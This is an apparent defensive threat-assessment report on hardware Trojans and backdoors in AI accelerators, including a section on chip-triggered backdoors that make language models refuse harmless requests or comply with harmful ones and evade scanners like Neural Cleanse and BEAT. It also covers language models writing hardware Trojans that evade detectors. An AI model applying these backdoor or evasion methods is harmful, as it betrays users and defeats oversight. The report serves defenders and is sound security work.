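HAMLOCK does not require later access to the aircraft, but it does require a supplier who can change both the model and the chip. The supplier edits the weights so that one to three units respond unusually strongly to a patch in the image. The rest of the model works normally and still gives the right answer. A circuit on the chip monitors those units, and when all of them pass a threshold, another circuit raises the score of the category the attacker wants.

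The monitoring circuit can be tiny because it only has to detect an unusually large value, not analyse the image. Suppose a unit normally outputs at most 0.8 but outputs 50 when the patch appears. In the 32-bit floating-point format, the eight exponent bits hold 126 for 0.8 and 132 for 50, so the circuit can tell them apart by comparing those bits with a threshold.

Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on four image datasets. On honest hardware, the edited models assigned at most 0.6% of images with the patch to the attacker's category. With the Trojan active, that share was 100% for the version that monitors one unit and 93% to 100% for the version that monitors three. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points. The team produced the circuits with chip-design software and did not have a chip manufactured.

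The paper's headline overhead, "as low as 0.01%", is at the low end of a wide range. The three-unit Trojan drew 0.0237 milliwatts in both accelerators. This added 3.39% to the power consumption of the one that used 0.70 milliwatts and 0.01% to that of the one that used 186.70. The percentage therefore depends mostly on how much power the host accelerator uses. The same Trojan would add about 0.0005% to the consumption of an onboard accelerator that drew five watts.

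A circuit can also count and store information between images, which an ordinary image classifier cannot do. In one test, the Trojan activated only when two separate patches appeared together. It could also activate after patches appeared in a certain order, or after a set number of images. A Trojan in the aircraft might stay inactive for the first year, even when marked trucks appeared, and activate only long after the acceptance trials had ended.

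It is less clear who could carry out this attack on the aircraft, because the armed service trains its own detector. However, software must convert the trained model to the accelerator's format, and a chip supplier that provides this software or does the conversion can change the weights during that step. On an accelerator that runs many different models, the attack also requires the software to assign the monitored units to the sabotaged part of the chip. A foundry that only manufactures the chip cannot change the weights or control that assignment.

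The service could compare the converted weights with its originals if it understands the supplier's format. A hash taken after conversion doesn't help, because it would be computed from the altered file. The published attack doesn't cover the ground server, since Amgain and colleagues consider custom accelerators and exclude commercial GPUs.

### Extending the attack to language models

Raising a single score can change "truck" to "empty road", but it cannot produce a paragraph that fits a user's question. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026) therefore edited the model's weights to produce a harmful response that depends on a key. The key is a set of extreme values in a few activations that ordinary text is unlikely to produce. When the trigger appears, the chip writes the key into the model's activations once, and the model then generates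 the response.

The chip detects the trigger by comparing up to eight pairs of activations and acts only if every pair is in the required order. If each pair had an independent 50% chance of being in that order, all eight would match at about one token in 256, and the Trojan would misfire about twice in a 500-token patrol report. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing pairs that are seldom in the required order in ordinary text, and by editing the weights to widen the difference.

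| Model and goal | Success on honest hardware | Success with the Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, refuse harmless requests | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, refuse harmless requests | 9.4% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, comply with harmful requests | 3.1% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, comply with harmful requests | 0% | 82.0% |

The chip can also detect whether the model is processing a prompt or generating an answer. Amgain and colleagues used this to build a Trojan that activates only when the model generates the trigger word. For example, a user might ask for a recommendation, and the model would begin answering normally but refuse to continue after naming a certain company. This version succeeded more than 99% of the time on both models. Screening users' prompts would not stop it, because the trigger isn't in them.

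The hardware evidence is much thinner. The circuit measurements come from an FPGA design for a model with about 260,000 parameters, whereas the main attacks used models with 1.5 to 7 billion. The Trojan reportedly added only four lookup tables, the small building blocks of an FPGA's logic. That figure is hard to take literally, because comparing two 32-bit numbers involves 64 input bits, and four six-input lookup tables can accept only 24. The design software probably saved space elsewhere, which hid some of the added logic. The Trojan's true size could still be very small relative to the whole design, which uses about 233,000 lookup tables.

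The border system isn't currently exposed to this attack. If the service adds a language model to the ground server, the model will run on a GPU whose manufacturer has no role in preparing the model. The threat would become relevant if the service sent a trained language model to a contractor and received it back on a custom chip, for example in a portable device for patrols.

### Why two clean inspections can miss one attack

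Neural Cleanse, one of the model scanners that Amgain and colleagues tried on HAMLOCK, searches for a small pattern that makes a model give the wrong label. The edited model has no such pattern when it runs on hardware without the malicious circuit, because it labels images correctly with or without the patch. Neural Cleanse and a second scanner, which looks for unusual weights, detected none of the edited models.

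An inspector who examines only the chip cannot recognise the Trojan's purpose without knowing which units the edited model uses as a signal. The Trojan consists of a few comparators and a circuit that changes a number, and an accelerator contains many of both. An inspector who looks for the dormant Trojan before anyone has loaded it will find an empty memory, and the model will pass every check because nobody has changed it.

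Testing the model and chip together is better in principle because the complete system does give wrong answers, but the tester still has to present the trigger to see them. Amgain and colleagues ran two detection methods on the complete HAMLOCK system, and both did little better than guessing in most tests.

A method called BEAT had more success with the language models that complied with harmful requests. It caught 93% to 97% of cases when the harmful response began at the first token, but no more than 12% when the Trojan let the model write 32 ordinary tokens first.

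A single company can carry out a split attack. If the owner sends a trained model to a firm that designs the accelerator and returns the two together, that firm can alter both. Two companies could also do it, with one publishing an edited model and the other building the chip. They would have to agree on the signal, unless the chip supplier can revise the model before delivery. The dormant Trojan needs access at two different times, which might involve a foundry and a repair depot that take orders from the same government.

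None of these papers reports a real attack. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks have not been widely observed on deep-learning accelerators. Because the attacks are hard to detect, however, the lack of widespread reports offers little reassurance.

### Making any model fail with age

A foundry can ruin the detector without knowing anything about it, because almost every AI model relies on multiplication. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* describes how to do this without adding a circuit.

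A multiplier consists largely of small adders, many of which add three bits. The order of the bits doesn't affect the sum, but it does affect how fast the adder's transistors age. One common type of transistor gradually slows down while a 0 at its input keeps it switched on. An attacker can swap two input wires to send the bit that is most often 0 to a transistor on which the multiplier's speed depends, making that transistor age faster.

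Manufacturers expect some ageing and set the clock slow enough to allow for it. Suppose a multiplier needs 1 nanosecond when new and 1.2 after four years of normal wear, and the clock allows 1.2. A sabotaged multiplier might reach 1.2 in its second year. It would pass every test until then, and afterwards it would give wrong answers for the numbers that take longest to multiply.

In simulations with a safety margin for four years of normal wear, accuracy stayed almost level at first and then fell. After four years, the average loss was 51% for image models, 26% for a model that classifies chemical compounds and 14% for a language model. An attacker can cause large losses by rewiring only a small part of the circuit. When the researchers changed only the slowest path through an 8-bit multiplier, about 3% of possible multiplications failed after four years, yet one image classifier lost 40%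 of its accuracy. Rewiring every path raised the failures to 16% and the loss to 55%.

These results come from models of transistor ageing, and nobody has manufactured and aged a sabotaged chip. A real chip's lifespan would depend heavily on its use. If the simulated ageing assumes continuous operation, four years is about 35,000 hours. A ground server that is always on would reach that point in four years, while an aircraft that flies 1,000 hours a year would take 35. This comparison is rough because temperature also affects ageing. According to the paper, the attack extends to the arithmetic units of GPUs, which would make the ground server more exposed than the aircraft.

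Under the standard classification, this change is always on and degrades performance. Because it has no trigger, the attacker cannot use it to hide only one truck or limit the harm to one customer. A foundry that sabotaged a popular commercial GPU this way would harm thousands of buyers, some of whom would investigate. Sabotaging a chip made only for the armed service carries less risk of discovery. The chip's maintainers would probably mistake the fault for ordinary wear and fit a spare, which could contain the same rewired adders.

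### An honest chip with hostile weights

A model's weights can also contain a backdoor that activates on particular hardware, even when nobody has tampered with the chip. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the security company CertiK loaded the same weights for a Qwen language model on a MacBook and on a cloud server with an Nvidia A100, then entered the same greeting on both. The model replied politely on the server, but on the MacBook it triggered a command that opened the Calculator program.

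The two machines handle extremely small numbers differently. Floating-point formats store the smallest numbers in a less precise form, called subnormal, and some hardware and software treat them as zero. When CertiK doubled 2⁻¹³⁰, the server returned 2⁻¹²⁹ and the MacBook returned 0. CertiK trained part of the model to depend on such a value. Later calculations can enlarge a tiny number but not zero, so the two machines process different signals.

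Weight2Shell falls outside embedded manipulation because both chips work as their makers intended. The attacker would be whoever supplies the weights. They must know how the target machine treats subnormal numbers but need no help from its manufacturer.

The attack still concerns hardware engineers, because it defeats the common practice of approving a model on one machine and running it on another. A detector could pass its tests on an office workstation and then fail on the aircraft. Researchers have also built models that behave normally until a standard compiler prepares them for a particular chip, so the compiled version needs testing too.

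The onboard detector is a poor target for the demonstrated version of Weight2Shell because the armed service trained the detector and it cannot run commands. If the detector uses 8-bit integers throughout, it also has no subnormal numbers. A language model that the service downloads for the ground server would be more exposed, especially if it can open files or start programs.

### What each supplier could do to the example system

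| Attack | Who could do it | Fewest parties | Required knowledge of the deployed model | Exposed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant Trojan | Design house, circuit-block vendor or foundry, with later access to the device | One, if it can also load the finished device; otherwise two | None at manufacture; later, the weights and their place in memory | Onboard accelerator |
| HAMLOCK | A supplier that controls the chip's design and converts the detector | One | All the weights, plus a small set of sample images | Onboard accelerator |
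| Language-model version | A contractor that installs a language model on a custom chip | One | All the weights, plus a few dozen sample inputs | Nothing at present |
| Faster ageing | Circuit-block vendor or foundry | One | None | Ground server first, then the onboard accelerator |
| Weight2Shell | Whoever supplies or edits the weights | One | Control of the weights, and knowledge of the target's arithmetic | A downloaded language model on the ground server |

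The foundry's entry in the draft threat model should now be split in two. The first entry covers faster ageing and keeps widespread failure as the attacker's goal. The second covers a dormant Trojan that hides one type of truck. The second entry's access field has to name both the foundry and whoever will load the weights, and its knowledge field can cite a crashed aircraft as the source of the attacker's knowledge.

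The draft doesn't mention the firm that converts the detector, and HAMLOCK needs its own entry under that firm. The service should find out whether the firm also designed the chip, because it would then control both halves of the attack.

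## Deciding whether a chip can be accepted

Suppose a batch of onboard accelerators arrives at the fleet's depot, and the armed service has to decide whether to fit them. The chips could contain any of the hardware Trojans in the draft threat model. Every available check compares a chip with a reference, such as a supplier's records, a set of expected outputs or the original design, and can only find differences between the two.

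### Supplier evidence

The cheapest check is to establish who made the chip and who has handled it since. *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), the US National Security Agency's guide for the most critical programmable chips, tells buyers to use authorised distributors, follow rules for storage and shipping, and consult GIDEP, a database in which US agencies and companies share reports of bad parts. Buyers should also verify a cryptographic identifier inside the chip, which shows that the chip is genuine.

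These steps work well against counterfeits and chips swapped at a repair depot. They don't reveal a Trojan that the foundry built in, because the altered chip has a genuine identifier and accurate paperwork.

### Review of the design

If the supplier agrees, reviewers can search the design for circuitry with no legitimate purpose. They may read the circuit's source code or its netlist, the list of logic gates and connections that software generates from that code. This is the best opportunity to catch a Trojan from a vendor of circuit blocks. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) found that Trojans written in source code leave stable patterns in the netlist that software can trace. Reviewers will not find anything the foundry adds later, because it isn't in the files they review.

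Many detectors use machine learning to label each gate as suspicious or harmless. Researchers usually test them on circuits from Trust-Hub, which offers several altered versions of the same few designs. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this repetition inflates the detectors' F1 scores. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the Trojan gates and most of its alarms are correct.

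One common type of detector scored 0.914 when gates from the same circuits appeared in both training and testing. The score fell to 0.636 when the test circuit was new but the training data included a closely related circuit, and to 0.460 when the whole design family was new. In the last case, the detector found 39% of the Trojan gates and wrongly flagged 0.31% of the harmless ones, which would mean about 3,100 false alarms on a chip with a million gates.

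The study covered only five families of small circuits, so the drop may not be the same size for an AI accelerator. But the armed service faces the same conditions as the study's hardest test, because it has no labelled examples of Trojans in its own chip.

False alarms are a burden even with better detectors, because someone has to examine each one by hand. According to *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026), only about 5% of the gates that one earlier detector flagged belonged to Trojans. For the best new detector in the comparison, the figure was 58%, with 2.4 false alarms per thousand gates.

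### AI that reviews circuits and AI that sabotages them

Language models can process a circuit's source code directly. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one to convert each module and line of code into a list of numbers, then trained classifiers to detect the malicious ones. The classifiers achieved an F1 score of 0.99 for whole modules and up to 0.93 for single lines, and the line-level results would show a reviewer where to look.

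The module score is less impressive than it sounds, because about 80% of the modules in the data contained Trojans. A program that called every module malicious would catch every Trojan and get an F1 score of 0.89. Real deliveries contain few Trojans or none, so a reviewer needs to know the false alarm rate on clean designs. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, wrote all the Trojans, and a human saboteur might work differently.

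AI also makes sabotage easier for anyone who can edit the source code. In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four language models write Trojans for four circuits and tested the Trojans against an improved detector. After up to four attempts, the Trojans evaded it in 36% of the 64 combinations of model, circuit and Trojan type. Those written by Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, evaded it in 68.75% of cases, up from 12.5% on the first attempt.

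Sreekumar and colleagues describe the remaining 64% as the detection rate, but this overstates the detector's performance. About 40% of the combinations ended with circuits that failed to compile or failed a functional test, and these failures should not count as detections. Claude Opus 4.5 produced twelve working Trojans in sixteen cases, and the detector caught one. Newer models will probably produce fewer broken circuits.

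AI-assisted review is more convincing when another tool confirms a possible flaw that the model has flagged. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to review the open-source design of an Nvidia accelerator. The agents flagged that the module that receives configuration commands might never check whether the sender is authorised. They wrote tests, and in simulation the module passed on 30 of 31 commands to other parts of the accelerator without such a check. The remaining command went to an unused address.

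The missing check was unintentional, and it becomes dangerous only if untrusted software can reach the module, which depends on the rest of the chip. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) identifies the lack of this wider context as a general weakness of current AI review, which does not cover whole systems that combine chips from several vendors in one package.

### Functional tests

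A tester can feed inputs to the finished chip and compare its outputs with the correct ones. This finds manufacturing defects and crude sabotage, but not a Trojan whose trigger never appears during the test.

Suppose the trigger is one particular 32-bit value and each test presents a random value. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. The chance that a billion tests include the right one is

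1 − (1 − 1/2³²)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.21

or about 21%. To raise it to 95%, the tester needs almost 13 billion tests, which would take less than four hours at a million per second. With a 64-bit trigger, a billion tests have about one chance in 18 billion of success. At the same speed, a 95% chance would take around 1.75 million years.

Both figures assume that a single input can activate the Trojan and that the tester would notice the effect. A circuit that activates only after 500 hours of operation will pass any shorter test, and the dormant Trojan will pass any test run before someone loads its weights.

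Engineers can improve the odds by choosing inputs that produce rare conditions inside the chip. *COVERT* (2026) applies a statistical version of this idea to off-the-shelf chips, whose buyers usually have no access to the design.

### Power and timing measurements

Even a dormant Trojan's circuitry draws some power and may slow nearby signals. A laboratory can therefore compare a suspect chip's power use and signal delays with those of a chip it knows to be clean. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), this typically works only if the Trojan makes up at least 0.01% to 0.1% of the design. Newer equipment may detect smaller Trojans.

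By this rule, the laboratory might detect the dormant weight-swapping Trojan, which enlarged its accelerator by 0.24%. It would almost certainly miss HAMLOCK, which uses about 0.0005% of a five-watt accelerator's power. One percentage is of area and the other of power, but the gap is large enough for the comparison to hold.

The harder problem is finding a clean chip for the comparison. If the foundry altered the layout, every chip in the batch contains the same Trojan, so they will all match. The rewired adders that age too quickly are also hard to detect, because a new chip still meets its timing specification. Running a few samples at high temperature and raised voltage for several weeks, as manufacturers do to test reliability, might expose them.

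### Imaging the chip against its design

A laboratory can also open a chip, photograph its circuits with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout that the design house sent to the foundry. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method on four chips from successive manufacturing generations. Each generation is named by a size in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means smaller features.

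The researchers could not alter finished chips, so one group altered the design files. It made ten small changes per chip, either adding a logic cell (a small block of transistors that performs one operation) or replacing one with another. A second group, which did not know where the changes were, ground and etched each chip from the back and photographed the lowest layer, where the cells are. Software then compared about 3.4 million cells with the altered files.

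| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | about 34 | about 23 | about 53 | about 36 |

The method found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among millions of cells, few enough for a small team to handle. Dirt caused some of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* notes that a single speck of dust on the 28 nm chip can hide a whole row of cells, and suggests that a clean room and a specialised microscope would help. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told COMPAMED that a new microscope would cost millions of dollars.

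Better images would solve only part of the problem. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* reanalysed the same photographs with an improved method and missed none of the original changes. But it also found five pairs of cells in the 28 nm standard-cell library that look identical and do different things. Most of the closest matches were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it.

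The team then simulated such a swap in a small 28 nm processor but did not manufacture the altered design. Replacing two cells made every program run with full privileges. A design house can protect itself by avoiding the indistinguishable cells, which the team expects would make the chip only slightly larger or slower.

The published experiment also covered far less silicon than an accelerator contains. The photographed area of the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimetre. At the same speed, one microscope would need about five months to photograph a chip of 100 square millimetres, and newer chips have smaller features that need higher magnification. The team photographed only the lowest layer, so it would have missed the swapped wires of the fast-ageing adders, which are in the metal layers above.

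Designers can also try to lay out a chip so that a foundry has no convenient place to insert a Trojan. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers in four teams hardened layouts for a 7 nm process while three attackers tried to insert Trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts had weak spots that an attacker could exploit.

### How many chips to examine

Imaging destroys the chip, so the service can examine only a sample. Suppose 1% of a large batch is altered and the laboratory never makes a mistake. The chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which first reaches 95% at n = 299. If the laboratory recognises an altered chip only half the time, the required sample rises to 598.

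A much smaller sample can reveal a change in the foundry's photographic masks. Every chip made with those masks has the change, so examining one chip well may be enough.

Sampling hardly helps when an attacker swaps a single chip. If one of the fleet's forty accelerators is altered, the service would have to destroy 38 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. The service therefore has to rely on identifiers, seals and records to detect a single chip replaced at a depot. The table compares this case with three kinds of Trojan.

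| Check | Trojan in a purchased circuit block | Circuit added by the foundry | Wires swapped by the foundry | Different chip fitted at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier evidence | No | No | No | Usually |
| Design review | Possibly | No | No | No |
| Functional tests | Only if the trigger appears | Only if the trigger appears | Not while the chip is new | Only if its outputs differ |
| Power and timing | Only with a clean reference | If it is large enough, with a clean reference | Not while the chip is new | Probably |
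| Imaging against the layout | No, because the layout includes it | Usually | Only if the laboratory images the wiring | Yes, but it destroys the chip |

Design review and imaging depend on each other, because a review shows that the layout is sound and imaging then shows that the foundry followed it. When the service buys an accelerator as a finished product, it has no layout and can do neither without the design house's help. It should ask for that help in the purchase contract, because the supplier has little reason to agree after the sale.

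### The Pentagon's levels of assurance

No buyer can afford every check on every chip, so the US Department of Defense decides how thoroughly to check a chip based on the consequences of failure. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels of assurance (LoA) for programmable and other custom chips.

| Level | If the system fails or an enemy subverts it | The most demanding attack it must withstand |
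|---|---|---|
| LoA1 | A meaningful loss, but essential capabilities remain available | One easy point of access, public technology, about six person-years of work |
| LoA2 | Grave harm, but backups exist and the failure does not spread widely | One difficult point of access or several easy ones, up to 50 work-years |
| LoA3 | Extremely grave harm, possibly a threat to the government's existence | Several difficult points of access and a national programme |

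A programme rates the whole system first, then its components. In NSA's example, an aeroplane needs LoA3, but some of its less critical components can have a lower level. A component must be rated at least as high as any other that trusts it or has an unfiltered connection to it. Subverting even a chip that only distributes power could be catastrophic.

The levels also depend on how useful an attack would be to the enemy. LoA1 covers attacks that an enemy can aim and time, and explicitly excludes a loss of reliability that has no trigger. Only LoA3 requires addressing "blind" attacks, NSA's term for those whose timing or target the enemy can't control.

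The border fleet would probably rate LoA1, because ground patrols could take over if the aircraft stopped flying. HAMLOCK falls within that level, since it uses published research and may need only one supplier. A dormant Trojan that requires both a foundry and a repair depot would probably belong to LoA2, and the fast-ageing adders to LoA3, so the service could fully meet LoA1 without protecting itself against either.

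Even the highest level offers limited help against a maker's own sabotage. One of the ten threats to programmable chips listed in the 2023 guide is an adversary who modifies a whole product family during its design. The only measure the guide lists for that threat is to contact the Joint Federated Assurance Center, the network of government laboratories behind the guidance.

The guidance is also incomplete. In 2022 NSA announced future guides for commercial off-the-shelf parts, such as the ground server's GPU, but its current list, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, contains none. NSA released guidance for application-specific chips, which include many AI accelerators, on 25 August 2026. It contains a threat catalogue with 18 categories and a set of LoA1 practices, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

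### From trusted factories to measured evidence

For many years the department guarded against sabotage mainly by buying sensitive chips from trusted foundries, which it had vetted in advance. The programme began in 2004 with IBM's factories. But few vetted factories can make the most advanced chips, so a buyer may have to choose between a trusted supplier and a modern accelerator.

Vetting also produces evidence about people and companies, but the chip itself may go unexamined. DoD (2014), a report on microelectronics policy, describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews the supply chain for critical components. The department later began Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance, an effort to obtain measured evidence about the chip, regardless of who made it. An Air Force review of that effort reported its findings in August 2023, according to MilitarySpot's *DoD Releases Findings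 of Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (2023).

Rambus, which sells security circuits for chips, points out that the August 2026 reports leave the existing requirements for trusted suppliers in place, and values the reports as a framework for cases that trust can't cover. Combining supplier vetting with measurement of the chips makes sense, because vetting can deter an insider whose work no microscope would reveal, and measurement can catch a vetted supplier's mistake.

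### US limits on Chinese-made chips

US purchasing law takes a simpler approach and excludes certain manufacturers. With limited exceptions, Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023 bars federal agencies from buying products or services with chips traceable to three Chinese companies: SMIC, which manufactures chips for other firms, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

The ban takes effect on 23 December 2027. The council that writes federal purchasing rules proposed the detailed regulations on 17 February 2026 and took comments until 20 April, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026). Contractors should check for a final rule before relying on the proposal's details. Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* adds that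 the ban also covers the three companies' affiliates and that the government can add more companies.

The accelerator's label alone will not show whether an American military aircraft complies, because an embedded board from an approved company could carry CXMT memory beside the accelerator. In *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*, the law firm Wiley advises contractors to start tracing their chips and finding alternatives now, since some may have to redesign their products.

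The law bans chips based on their origin, not on evidence of tampering. It may therefore exclude sound chips from SMIC, and it would allow a sabotaged chip from a factory in another country. The ban reduces three suppliers' influence over government systems, but an assessor should not record it as evidence that the remaining chips are free of tampering.

### Three public allegations

A public accusation against a chip can force a buyer to decide quickly, often before anyone has published much evidence. Three well-known disputes differ mainly in what outsiders could examine.

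In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs published *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*. They studied the ProASIC3, a programmable chip from Actel, which Microsemi had since bought. They extracted a secret key by measuring the chip as it worked, and the key unlocked undocumented functions through the chip's debug connection. They argued that someone with the key could read or change the customer's design.

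Microsemi denied designing any feature to bypass its customers' security. It said that the key related to an internal test facility, which required the customer's own passcode, and that customers could disable access altogether. Robert Graham, an independent security researcher, argued that such debugging functions are common and that there was no evidence of deliberate sabotage or of involvement by China, which some news reports had blamed.

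The accusers had named a part that anyone could buy and described what it did, so the dispute became about why the functions were there. Laboratory measurements can show that hidden access exists, but establishing intent takes other evidence, such as design records or testimony. A buyer doesn't need to know the intent to act. For the border fleet, an undocumented way into a chip would be a reason to demand the blocking setting or choose another part.

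Bloomberg presented no such object in its reports about Supermicro, an American server maker. In *The Big Hack* (2018), Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to Supermicro circuit boards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. It cited 17 anonymous sources. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies.

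Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security specialist Bloomberg had quoted, later said its account closely resembled hypothetical attacks he had described to the reporter. Investigators hired by Supermicro tested some of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Another researcher, Trammell Hudson, showed that a small added chip could in principle interfere with a server's management firmware.

Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second investigation, *The Long Hack*, in 2021. It drew on more than 50 sources, quoted a former senior FBI official by name, and described altered firmware as well as added chips. Supermicro called it a collection of inaccurate allegations.

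Neither side's evidence was conclusive. Hudson's demonstration made the attack plausible but was not evidence that it had happened. Clean samples cannot rule out a few altered boards sent to chosen customers, for the same reason that sampling fails to find one altered chip in forty. The accusers had the easier task, because a single altered board with records of its origin would have let independent laboratories check the central claim, but Bloomberg made no such board public. The reports justify checking servers for added parts and changed firmware, but they are weak grounds for treating implants in Supermicro boards as established fact.

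China's internet regulator gave even less technical detail when it summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with US export rules. Its notice included no test results. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

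Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that such features would give hackers a way in. In December 2025 it announced optional monitoring software that can help data-centre owners see where their GPUs are. Customers install this software themselves, so it is not evidence that the H20 has a hidden tracker. The bills in Congress are not evidence of one either, but they give a foreign buyer a fair reason to ask whether the chip has one.

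Chinese laboratories can buy or borrow an H20, so they can look for the alleged functions. A strong accusation would identify the exact hardware and firmware, describe the signal that causes a shutdown or reveals a location, and let a laboratory outside China repeat the result on another card. Nvidia has the harder task of showing that the functions don't exist. It could let independent reviewers inspect the design and firmware and record everything a card sends over a monitored network. Even then, they could miss a shutdown triggered by a 64-bit value or a clock set years ahead.

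## Assessing corruption of sensor readings

An accelerator with intact weights and no hidden circuit still gives a wrong answer when its sensor readings are false. The smuggler beside the border road can't touch the aircraft's chips, but radio waves, light and sound from the roadside may reach its sensors. Whether they do harm depends on distance, aim and how the sensor works. The range of published attacks varies from a few centimetres to more than a hundred metres.

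### How other energy becomes a reading

A sensor converts a physical quantity into a voltage. Other kinds of energy can produce the same voltage, and the voltage alone doesn't reveal its source. A microphone, for example, has a thin membrane that moves when sound reaches it. A laser can also move the membrane by heating it, which makes the microphone output a signal as if it had picked up a sound. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, in *Taxonomy and challenges of out-of-band signal injection attacks and defenses*, write that the conversion from physical quantity to voltage "fundamentally cannot be authenticated".

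*Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides these unintended responses into two kinds. A sensor may respond to the kind of energy it is designed to measure but outside its intended range, as when a microphone picks up ultrasound, or to a different kind of energy, as with the laser. Data sheets rarely mention either, because manufacturers mostly test a sensor's accuracy with normal inputs.

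Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, put this into mathematical form. They treat a sensor as a chain of parts, typically a transducer (which produces the first voltage), an amplifier, a filter and an analogue-to-digital converter. Each part has a transfer function, a rule that gives its output for any input:

xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the legitimate signal entering part i, nᵢ is noise and fᵢ is the transfer function. The output xᵢ₊₁ goes into the next part. An attacker who sends a physical signal aᵢ adds something to the noise:

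xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ + hᵢ(aᵢ))

The function hᵢ describes the accidental route into the circuit, such as a wire that acts as an antenna. An attack therefore succeeds only if enough of the signal gets in through hᵢ and the remaining parts turn it into a reading that helps the attacker. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (2019) similarly separates the circuit from the converter, and argues that the electrical properties of real systems stop attackers from setting a reading to any exact value they like.

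The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because ordinary sampling can make a fast vibration look like a slow, believable one, an effect called aliasing. Suppose a converter samples an accelerometer 1,000 times a second while something shakes the sensor 990 times a second. Each sample falls slightly earlier in the vibration's cycle than the last, so the samples trace a wave of 10 cycles a second. If the shaking speeds up to exactly 1,000 cycles a second, every sample falls at the same point in the cycle, and the sensor reports a constant acceleration that doesn't exist.

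A filter in front of the converter should remove such fast signals. But real filters only partly weaken signals just above their cut-off frequency, so a strong one can still get through.

A filter can hide the attack. Suppose interference makes an amplifier's input alternate between +3 and −3 volts, with equal time at each, but the amplifier can't output more than +1 volt. The output then alternates between +1 and −3 volts, which averages −1. A later filter smooths away the alternation, as it should, and passes on a steady −1 volt. Yan and colleagues warn that a strong filter placed after such distortion can mask the traces of the original signal.

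A device can pass the usual electromagnetic compatibility tests and still be vulnerable to these attacks. The tests check for accidental interference, and Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have successfully attacked compliant devices that had shielding, filters and proper grounding.

### Satellite navigation: jamming and spoofing

A navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a signal that arrives 100 nanoseconds late makes its satellite seem 30 metres farther away. The signals come from about 20,000 kilometres up and reach the ground with a power of roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts, so the signal from a modest roadside transmitter can easily be stronger. On an aircraft, the receiver's antenna normally sits on top, and the aircraft's body weakens signals from below, but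 this may not offset the transmitter's advantage in strength.

Jamming drowns out satellite signals with noise. The receiver stops reporting a position, so the operator knows something is wrong, although a broken antenna could also be the cause. The attacker does not need to aim precisely or know where the aircraft is.

Spoofing replaces the satellites' signals with counterfeits, and the receiver goes on reporting a position that looks normal. If every counterfeit arrives equally late, the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock and the position doesn't change, so the attacker has to shift the signals' timing relative to one another. Because a sudden jump of 300 metres would look suspicious, a careful attacker starts with signals that match the aircraft's true position, then gradually moves the reported position away from it. This requires tracking the aircraft continuously.

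In 2012 Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed the GPS signals received by a small helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico, from several hundred metres away. The false signals made the drone appear to rise, so it descended until a safety pilot took over. The drone was hovering, which made it much easier to match the false signals to the real ones than it would be on a patrol flight.

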